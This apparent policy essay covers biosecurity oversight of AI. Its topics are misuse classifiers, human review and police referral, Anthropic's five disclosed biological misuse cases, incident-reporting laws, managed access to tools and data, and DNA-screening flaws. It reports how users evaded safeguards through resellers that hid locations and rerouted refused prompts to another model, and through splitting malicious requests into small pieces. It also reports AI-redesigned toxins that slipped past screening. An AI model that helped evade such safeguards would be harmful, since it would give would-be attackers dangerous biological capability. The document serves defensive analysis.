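If the customer with the failing cell culture starts asking about a dangerous virus, a filter may flag the conversation. According to the security firm NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 uses a fast classifier to pick out anything about biology or hacking, and a second model then decides whether the answer would break the rules. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes flagged questions to a less capable model. In both systems, software has decided whether the customer gets his answer, but nobody has yet assessed the customer himself.

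A flag alone is weak evidence against a user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin of very likely harmless questions that the filter blocks anyway. It gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Early questions in such a project might look much like those of someone planning a poisoning.

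The company must also have kept a conversation for anyone to review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting switched off the biological filters on conversations by about 50,000 contractors who rated and tested Anthropic's models. The setting also switched off logging, so no warning reached a reviewer.

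A human reviewer decides whether the customer broke the rules and whether the case needs investigation. The reviewer looks at the customer's earlier conversations, payment method and location, and checks whether other accounts share those details. One conversation is often not enough to decide either question. In its investigation of an Iranian group building spyware, Anthropic found that Claude had refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the group split the work into small pieces. In biology, the reviewer may also need a virologist to judge whether the answers would have worked.

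A company needs less proof to ban a customer than to accuse him of misuse. It can close his account because he lied about his location, without deciding why he wanted the biological information. But a ban also warns him that someone has noticed, and the company can no longer monitor him if he moves to another service. Reviewers who suspect a serious crime should call the authorities before closing the account. They should preserve the records in every case, because investigators can't recover deleted logs even with a warrant.

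The hardest decision is whether to refer a user to the police, and the best-documented example does not involve biology. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that the company has since promised more flexible criteria and direct lines to Canadian police, and that one of its vice presidents said it would report the account today.

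An imminence test works even less well for biology than for shootings. Someone trying to make a pathogen might spend a year on failed cultures, and by the time an attack was imminent, he might no longer need a chatbot. A better test would be whether a qualified reviewer who has looked at the whole account can find a convincing innocent explanation. If she can't, and the possible harm is grave, the company should refer the case even without a known target or date.

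A company can refer a case without identifying the customer. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows officials to receive user data only through valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, so a less urgent referral would describe the pattern of activity without naming the customer. Companies report suspected crimes to the FBI. They can warn other developers directly or perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. A fusion centre, if one is built, could receive both the crime reports and the warnings.

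### Writing a useful report

An agency needs enough detail to decide whether to act, but it seldom needs the conversation itself at first. A reviewer might write the following about the cell-culture customer:

"Over three weeks, one account asked for help with a stalled culture, then asked about a virus on the export-control list. Our filter blocked the questions about the virus. Our virologist thinks our answers about the culture could have saved a trained person several days. We found no institution linked to the account, but the user may be a student with a private email address. We have preserved the records under reference 417. Our duty officer can answer questions at any hour."

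An official who reads this report learns what happened, how much the model helped and how sure the company is, and gets a possible innocent explanation to check. The report contains no names, working advice or description of the problem the customer had solved. An agency biologist who needs the transcripts can request them by reference number and read them at the company's office.

Another AI company, by contrast, can search its own records for the same payment pattern, proxy service or method of getting past a filter, but it can't do much with a virologist's opinion of someone else's answers. A warning between companies can therefore leave out almost all the biology, but it should still give the reason for concern, because otherwise the recipient may treat the user as an ordinary spammer.

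Anthropic made a similar distinction in its September 2026 threat report. It published internet domains, a network address and app names for a network of fake dating apps. But it withheld the institutions, the countries and most of the technical detail in its biological cases, because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

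Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it involved hacking, surveillance, fraud or conventional weapons. Five cases concerned biology, and Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of such possible misuse of its own services.

The first case began in May 2026, when the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. They seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The filter had blocked all the requests, but Anthropic investigated further because of the military affiliation. Anthropic found a reseller serving dozens of life scientists in countries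 where it does not offer its models. The reseller hid its customers' locations and used a service that kept no record of their conversations. It had also built a way to send questions to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, and the company judged that those models gave mostly clerical help. A customer of a different reseller got much more help from the far stronger Opus 5, which took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system.

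The remaining two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. One built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them, which could have produced painkillers or paralysing agents. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filter let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

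Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. All five projects had plausible peaceful uses, and even a scientist's sincere explanation might not have established that the work was harmless. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein was still concerned that a military institution was doing such work.

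Anthropic banned the accounts it found and used the cases to improve its safeguards. It banned the two toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, so it did not have to determine their purpose. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found. For the other four cases, it says only in general terms that it shared intelligence "where appropriate". The chikungunya reseller was back within days. Claude later helped edit results from the same research, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

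### How outsiders read the cases

Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, reviewed the report before publication and told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read it in advance and thought it provided real-world evidence for fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to make pathogens.

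Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's evidence. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying it was "not possible to determine" what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. The pathogens cause disease naturally in various parts of the world, and the US military also funds research on infections that threaten its troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the funding, the institution's connections and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. The use of a false location could be a sign of secrecy, or could mean only that a scientist wanted the best available tool. Koblentz's caution seems right, particularly as Anthropic says it cannot establish intent.

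A carefully worded report can become more alarming when others retell it. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that all 35 involved potentially concerning activity. An agency that received only the news story could think it had several times as many cases to investigate as Anthropic's description suggests.

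Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes an unnamed user of X who complained that Anthropic was saying more things "that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, because without the names, countries or transcripts, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic described the work accurately or chose representative cases. The company also has an interest in concluding that advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only through trusted-user programmes, since it runs one. But it did disclose embarrassing failures, including the reseller's quick return. It could answer much of the criticism by letting a few vetted biologists read the transcripts and publish whether they agree with its account.

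### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI and Google also publish reports on malicious use of their models, but neither appears to have published a comparable set of biological cases. OpenAI's reports have mostly described influence campaigns, hacking and fraud. Google's come largely from its Threat Intelligence Group and focus on hackers, including those working for governments. Both companies have warned about rivals copying their models.

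That leaves a conspicuous gap, at least for OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* rates all three models in that family "High" for biological and chemical risk, so the company evidently considers dangerous requests a serious possibility. Outsiders can't tell whether it found no such cases or reported them privately. Its most detailed account of deciding not to call the police is the Tumbler Ridge letter, which it wrote to a government minister after the killings.

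The companies could make their practices comparable without describing any experiments. Every six months, each could publish how many biological flags its staff reviewed, how many accounts it closed and how many cases it referred to police or other companies. Google and OpenAI already publish similar counts of government requests for user data. A company that looks harder will find more, so the figures would not work as a ranking, but a developer that reviewed thousands of flags and referred no cases would at least have to explain why.

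### Ten real alarms among 100,000

False alarms are an even greater problem for biology than for the nuclear classifier, because far more people have good reason to discuss biology. In a hypothetical example, people have 100 million conversations about biology with a company's models in a year, and 10 are malicious. The filter catches 99 per cent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, or about 100,000.

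It therefore catches about 10 malicious conversations (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and raises about 100,000 false alarms (99,999,990 × 0.001). A flagged conversation has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. Catching all 10 would barely change those odds, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would raise them to about 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the company adds a slower automated reviewer that reads the whole account. It keeps 95 per cent of the malicious conversations and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones. Human specialists then read the conversations it keeps, and they keep 90 per cent of the malicious ones and clear 98 per cent of the harmless ones.

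| Stage | Malicious conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Chance that one is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10 | 99,999,990 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the filter | 9.9 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| After the second review | 9.4 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 107 |
| After the specialists | 8.5 | About 20 | About 3 in 10 |

Specialists would need 50,000 hours to read all 100,000 flagged conversations at half an hour each, which is roughly a year of full-time work for 28 people. The second review reduces this to about 500 hours, which one person could do in three months.

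The agency benefits even more. If each referral took one day to investigate, the raw alarms would occupy about 450 investigators for a year. The 28 or 29 that survive all the reviews would take one investigator about six weeks. But roughly 20 of the people referred would still be innocent, so the investigator should begin with discreet checks, such as whether the person works at a real laboratory, before anyone visits them. The agency also can't treat a lack of referrals as evidence of safety, because one or two of the 10 malicious conversations never reach it.

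These figures assume that each stage makes different mistakes. Suppose 2,000 of the false alarms come from professional virologists whose work closely resembles weapons research, and the second reviewer clears only half of them. About 2,000 harmless conversations would then reach the specialists instead of 1,000. Another model reading the same conversations won't help much with this group. The company needs new information, such as confirmation of the user's employer, or help from an agency that can compare the case with a suspicious DNA order.

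Anthropic's review of its contractors' conversations showed how useful such information can be. After discovering that the filters had been off, the company used a Claude model to search about 133 million exchanges. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful were potentially dual-use.

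Anthropic could make that last cut from 1,197 to 62 because it knew who the people were and what it had asked them to do. The software could not have made it by reading the biology more carefully. Anthropic doesn't have that information about a stranger who signs up with a private email address. The searching model may also have missed some misuse.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, but the act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign. The Trump administration has tried to weaken state laws on AI, so the American rules may not last.

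| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | The company's own judgement | None | Whomever the company chooses | Whatever the parties agree, within existing law |
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after theft of model weights or loss of control, or certain dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from public-records requests, with anonymised annual summaries |
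| New York RAISE Act | Broadly similar safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Largely modelled on California's rules |
| EU code of practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious security breach | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

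None of Anthropic's five cases would clearly have triggered a report under these laws, because nobody was hurt, nobody stole a model's weights, and Claude did not escape anyone's control. The cell-culture customer would not trigger one either. Under these laws, officials mostly learn about an incident after it has happened, but a biological attack is easiest to stop months earlier, when the only evidence is a pattern of odd questions.

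California requires some information earlier. About every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The summary may reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but it won't identify customers who might misuse it.

Some critics want stricter requirements for AI companies. After Anthropic's disclosures, Representative Greg Casar complained to Common Dreams that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases but noted that it did both voluntarily. Gounder also reports Inglesby's concern that no US policy requires companies to evaluate their models for biological risks.

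*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), written after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, proposes a law that would require online services to report clear threats to the police. It also proposes an independent body of experts to review harder cases, so that companies would not have to decide them alone. This body is especially promising for biology because a small AI company may have no virologist. It could also notice when several companies had each reported part of the same project.

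A poorly drafted duty to report would encourage companies to refer cases that the review stages are meant to filter out. American banks must report suspicious transactions and can face penalties if they don't. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, partly because a needless report costs a bank much less than a missing one. Under a similar rule, the company in the invented example would have good reason to send the FBI all 1,000 conversations that remained after the second review. The law should require a referral only after a qualified person has reviewed the account, and should protect a company that honestly decides not to refer.

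### What companies promise

Until such a law exists, officials depend partly on what companies have promised in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 of these frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company could have scored 54 per cent by adopting the best existing promise on every criterion.

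Companies did better on promises to share information with other developers and governments, but their scores varied much more. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90 per cent for saying what they would share and with whom. Anthropic promised to tell a US government body when a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard, and to share information about worrying chemical or biological abilities with bodies such as AI safety institutes. Amazon scored 75 per cent and Google DeepMind 50 per cent. OpenAI scored only 10 per cent because it mentioned working with government and industry but did not say what it would tell them. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25 per cent or less.

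These grades measure written promises, which can differ from practice. OpenAI gave British testers deep access to its models despite its vague framework. Companies can also weaken a promise without explaining why. The February 2025 version of xAI's framework committed the company to immediately notify the police of an imminent threat, but a later version said only that it "may" do so.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. This could make specific promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Regulators could reduce that temptation by setting a minimum, such as which agency a company must notify of a dangerous biological capability and within how many days.

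### A warning before anyone is harmed

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a federal channel for reports about models rather than users. People who discover a dangerous new ability in a model, such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers, would report it to a coordinator. The coordinator would check how urgent the report is and pass it to a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts, which would verify the danger and organise the defence. A threat that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

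The Federation would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report, and expects most early reports to come from five to ten companies. Others could report voluntarily, with protection for whistleblowers and trade secrets. The Federation puts the coordinator's initial budget at $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. That would pay for a careful review of every report, but no agency could review 100,000 flagged conversations as carefully.

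The proposal needs a different host agency. The Federation chose the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whose role in collecting companies' test results ended when President Biden's executive order was revoked. The Federation also listed CAISI, under its earlier name, as an alternative. CAISI would be the better choice today because it could check a report quickly, although it would need more staff.

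The Federation illustrates its system with a model that can find flaws in computer networks. The government confirms the danger, then uses the same model to find and repair the flaws. A biological working group would seldom have such a neat solution. If a company reported that its model could get stalled experiments working again, the Energy Department's biologists could verify the finding and the company could restrict access. Officials could also ask DNA suppliers to look more closely at certain orders and tell other developers to test for the same ability. None of these steps can begin until the company reports, so it should report as soon as it has credible evidence, even if its testing is unfinished.

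## Sharing data, tools and models with researchers

A report to CAISI or the FBI reaches few of the scientists who could build a defence. Vaccine designers and engineers who write DNA-screening software need the data, tool or model itself, and most of them work outside government and the large AI companies. *Managed access* means giving such material only to vetted users, often in tiers based on sensitivity. In the H5N1 case, American officials could not offer this middle option between publishing and withholding.

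### How managed access works

Suppose a university team builds an AI tool that predicts which changes to a virus would let it escape an existing vaccine. Vaccine makers want the tool so they can prepare for next year's strains, but an attacker could use it to look for strains the vaccine won't stop.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a procedure for such cases. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) after interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Under this procedure, the team first assigns its tool to one of four risk levels by asking how someone could misuse it, and then whether anything increases the danger, such as training on new laboratory data that nobody else has or an ability to work across many organisms. A tool that only predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at level 1,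 while the vaccine-escape tool belongs at level 4 if the team trained it on dangerous viruses and checked it with new experiments.

The team then decides what to hand over. Anyone who downloads the whole model can strip out its safeguards and pass on copies. Someone who uses it through a hosted service sends in questions and gets back answers, while the model stays on the team's computers. Hosted access therefore needs lighter checks:

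| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identified users with a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Identified users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified users with a reason to use the tool |

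A researcher who wanted to download a level 2 tool would have to show a working email address and a link to a suitable institution. For level 3, the team might also call the researcher or ask for a passport, and look for the researcher's publications. For level 4, it would read grant documents or speak to a colleague who knew the project. Carter and Butchello took many of these checks from firms that make DNA to order, which often ask for more, including a signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

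Checks on why an applicant wants access are the weakest part of vetting. Edward You, a former FBI agent who worked on the 2010 federal guidance for DNA suppliers, writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the officials and scientists involved got good at judging what people were ordering but did much less to understand why. A grant letter shows that a project exists, but not what else the applicant plans to do or who else will use her account.

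Terms of use and monitoring fill some of that gap. Carter and Butchello propose that the licence for a level 3 or 4 tool forbid further sharing, and they prefer that users sign it rather than click "I agree". If the tool is hosted, the team can also log how much each person uses it. The team should call a user who normally asks for 20 predictions a week and suddenly asks for 20,000, and it can cut off her access if her explanation is poor. Once a user has downloaded the tool, the team can do little about misuse except take legal action.

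### Who should decide

A tool's developers understand it best, but a university laboratory whose students leave every few years will struggle to keep vetting strangers indefinitely. A shared platform could vet them more consistently. Carter and Butchello found that US national laboratories already have the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures, but foreign scientists might hesitate to rely on a platform run by the American government. One interviewee thought some researchers would be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their interests might make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Jaime Yassif of NTI says the organisation will define its risk tiers more precisely and help build a demonstration platform.

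Every rule for admitting people prevents some research. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the vaccine-escape tool and two of them mean harm. With no checks, both get it. A check that stops one of the two and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the others turns away about 50 honest scientists. Offering those 50 the hosted version would let them do much of their work at a modest risk. The 50 excludes honest people who see the form and decide not to apply.

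The person who decides may not weigh these losses evenly. A developer who wants citations has a reason to be lax, while an official has a reason to be strict, because she will be blamed for an attack but not for a vaccine that nobody invented. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a decision-maker "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons". Most tools would need only a host that applies published rules and an outside panel that hears appeals. Only the few tools at level 4 justify sending every application to such a panel.

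### The flaw in DNA screening

Researchers have taken one dangerous finding through the whole process, from a private warning to managed release. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop. They asked whether freely available AI tools could redesign a harmful protein so that DNA suppliers' screening software would no longer recognise it. The software relied largely on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and the AI tools could change a protein's sequence while keeping its predicted shape.

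Horvitz and Wittmann produced thousands of versions of one well-known toxin and asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. Up to 100 per cent got through, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* (Ticong, 2025).

The two men quietly sent their results to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the flaw the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing a term for a software weakness that defenders don't yet know about. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and adopted their usual approach of repairing a flaw before announcing it. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, a scientist at a company that makes screening software, asked early on whom the group should tell. They decided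 that anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include.

Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had the first fix within a week or two. But it dealt with a single toxin, so the group expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses, to see whether it would work for others, and built better fixes. In about July 2024 they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has more than 40 members in ten countries, and directed it to the updated software. A preprint followed in December 2024. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* the following October.

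The test covered about 76,000 designs, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software caught nearly all the proteins in their original form. Before the repair, it did much worse on the redesigned ones, though results varied by product. Wittmann says some products flagged hardly any of the designs that computer predictions rated most likely to work. After the repair, about 3 per cent of variants still got through.

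Nobody made any of these proteins in a laboratory, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. Many of the 3 per cent may be harmless, as may many of the designs that passed before the repair. The repair helps only where suppliers install it, and most screening was still voluntary in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). James Diggans of Twist, a co-author, wants the study repeated every six months, because its AI tools were already two years old when the paper came out.

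The secrecy also left consortium members outside the small group without a warning for about nine months, and any that used their own software may have had no repair in that time. Telling all of them at once would have spread news of the flaw through dozens of organisations before anyone had a general solution. Waiting was probably right, because the largest platforms already had the first repair.

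### Publishing the study in tiers

Wittmann estimates that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years, much longer than fixing the software. The group consulted governments and biosecurity specialists, some of whom wanted full disclosure while others wanted very little. When it submitted a manuscript without the most sensitive details, Science's peer reviewers asked to see some of them.

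The solution involved the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and another co-author, says that for each item, the group asked whether publishing it would change the risk at all, given what a person could already do with open tools. This test often favoured publication, and the Science paper includes much that the preprint left out.

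The group sorted what remained into three tiers. The first holds the redesigned sequences, which would save an attacker some work. The second adds a record of which sequences the software caught and therefore which it missed. The third is the code that produced the sequences, which other scientists need to repeat the study or build better screening.

According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), a scientist who wants access tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she plans to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves, she signs an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. Alexanian says that someone without a recognised institution can explain why, and that IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons and invites a reply. IBBIS can release the material publicly when the risk has passed. Another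 trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed, and Microsoft has funded an endowment to keep the arrangement going permanently.

Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) places the decision in a long debate among biologists, who depend on open discussion and on other laboratories repeating their work. The IBBIS arrangement answers part of that concern, since sceptics can get the data and check the results. But they have to request it from IBBIS, whose technical lead helped write the paper and whose endowment came from Microsoft, which led the study. It helps that Microsoft can't threaten to withhold money it has already paid, but adding a few reviewers with no connection to the study would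 help more.

Other teams may find the arrangement hard to afford. Carter and Butchello describe a small, unnamed organisation with very similar material that expected to spend staff time on every applicant and perhaps pay legal fees for data agreements and export controls. Few university laboratories have a sponsor who will cover these costs indefinitely.

### Graded levels for biological data

IBBIS controls access to the results of one study, while Bloomfield and colleagues want rules for whole classes of data, including data that nobody has collected yet. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from each kind of data. The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

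| Level | What it covers, in general terms | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which species they infect | Accredited identity |
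| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people behave, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Advance screening of users, in a secure environment |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*, a sealed computer system that holds the data. They would run their code there and take out only results that a reviewer has checked. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. Training a large AI model inside one is harder because it needs far more computing power and the finished model may retain what it learned. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar users from taking out the raw weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data.

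Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules, which would apply to companies as well as to scientists with federal grants. The lead scientist would classify her data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board, and a local or regional committee would have to check her decision by a set deadline. She could appeal to an independent body. Congress would also pay for a secure environment that small laboratories could use. If Congress is slow to act, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could start with rules for its own grantees.

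The proposal covers only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already online. It focuses on data because good data about dangerous viruses is expensive and takes expertise to produce, while code and computing power are widely available. If the most hazardous data stayed under control, developers could release some models openly with less worry about what users might later train them to do.

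Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for treating some biological data like sensitive health records. The abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader appeal that followed a conference on the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Scientists who support that appeal don't necessarily endorse these five levels. In 2024, DHS also suggested keeping some sensitive data out of public databases.

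Scientists who favour open data have several objections. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia post, praises the framework but also discusses how it might have applied in the first weeks of the pandemic, when laboratories everywhere needed data on a new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That exemption would cover the new virus but perhaps not its relatives, and vaccine designers in early 2020 relied heavily on earlier work on related coronaviruses. The board should therefore be able to release data on a whole family of viruses within hours, without waiting for officials to agree on what to call the outbreak.

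Controls also tend to restrict more data than intended. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* describes a University of Louisville researcher who wanted brain scans and questionnaires from a large NIH-supported study. Because the study also held genetic data, new security rules applied to all of it, and his group lost access for two months because it lacked compliant servers. A database of viruses could have the same problem if one level 3 table restricted access to all the others. Storing the tables separately would avoid much of this.

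The levels may also be in the wrong order. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are more useful to a dangerous model than its genetic sequence, but they acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, much of the level 1 data would need stricter controls, which would hinder ordinary virology far more.

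Managed access could also give scientists more data than they have now. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) complains that American biological data sits in separate collections that don't work together, and proposes a managed access framework partly to fix this. The Belfer Center's August study, by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, similarly considers both the risks and the benefits of biological data. It treats biological data and biological AI tools as separate problems of prevention, with findings and recommendations for each, but also counts data on biological function as a means of resilience. One contributor worked on plans for a national data foundry. Such a foundry would have to set its access rules before it opened, because the data most useful for designing treatments may also be the data most in need of protection.

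### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers already restrict what their models learn by leaving viruses out of the training data. Evo 2, whose developers left out many viruses, did badly at predicting how mutations would affect human viruses. ESM3, a protein design model, got noticeably worse at virus tasks when its developer removed viral proteins. Both exclusions worked as intended, but they also made the models less useful to people who work on vaccines.

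The effect doesn't last if users can retrain the model. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 harmful human viruses. The model got better at predicting human viruses it had not seen, and gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Evo 2's weights are public, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can try the same thing. The proposed data levels would not prevent this, because many sequences of human viruses are already in public databases.

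EvolutionaryScale has kept more control over its ESM3 model. Carter and Butchello report that it offers the model through a hosted service and openly releases only a smaller version. A host can inspect users' data before letting them retrain a model, which makes it much harder for them to add back data that the developer excluded from training.

Removing knowledge from a finished model is harder still. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that a dangerous ability is hard to define, trace to particular data or remove without damaging other abilities. Many removal methods only hide the ability. The paper favours controlling who can use it, so that a verified virologist could get an answer that an unverified user could not.

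Few makers of biological tools do this. The survey that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. It found no correlation between how easy a tool was to misuse and how freely available it was, so developers don't seem to be holding back the riskier ones. NTI's *Risky Business* says that openly available protein design tools have almost none of the kinds of safeguards that large companies put on chatbots. NTI proposes software to screen what users enter into those tools. That would work on a hosted service, but users who had downloaded a tool could delete the screening software.

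### Stronger models for vetted biologists

General-purpose models are easier to control because Anthropic and OpenAI run their best ones on their own servers. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected at once when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and rerouted some biology questions to an older model. Rerouting can also spoil an experiment, since a scientist may get some answers from Fable 5 and others from the older model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises research teams to record which model handled each request.

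Vetted researchers can avoid this by getting access to the less restricted Mythos line through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. The program was invitation-only in September, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now says that life sciences researchers can apply. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. A laboratory that sent it 50 million tokens a month and received 10 million back would pay $800 a month.

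Users of an earlier version, Mythos 5, also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to UStack's *Claude Mythos*, a product listing from June. This requirement lets the company investigate misuse, but it may deter a hospital with patient data or a drug company with an unpatented molecule.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its mainline models for legitimate biological work. Applicants have to describe their organisation and what they intend to do. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biological model can separately seek access to GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026 for life sciences research.

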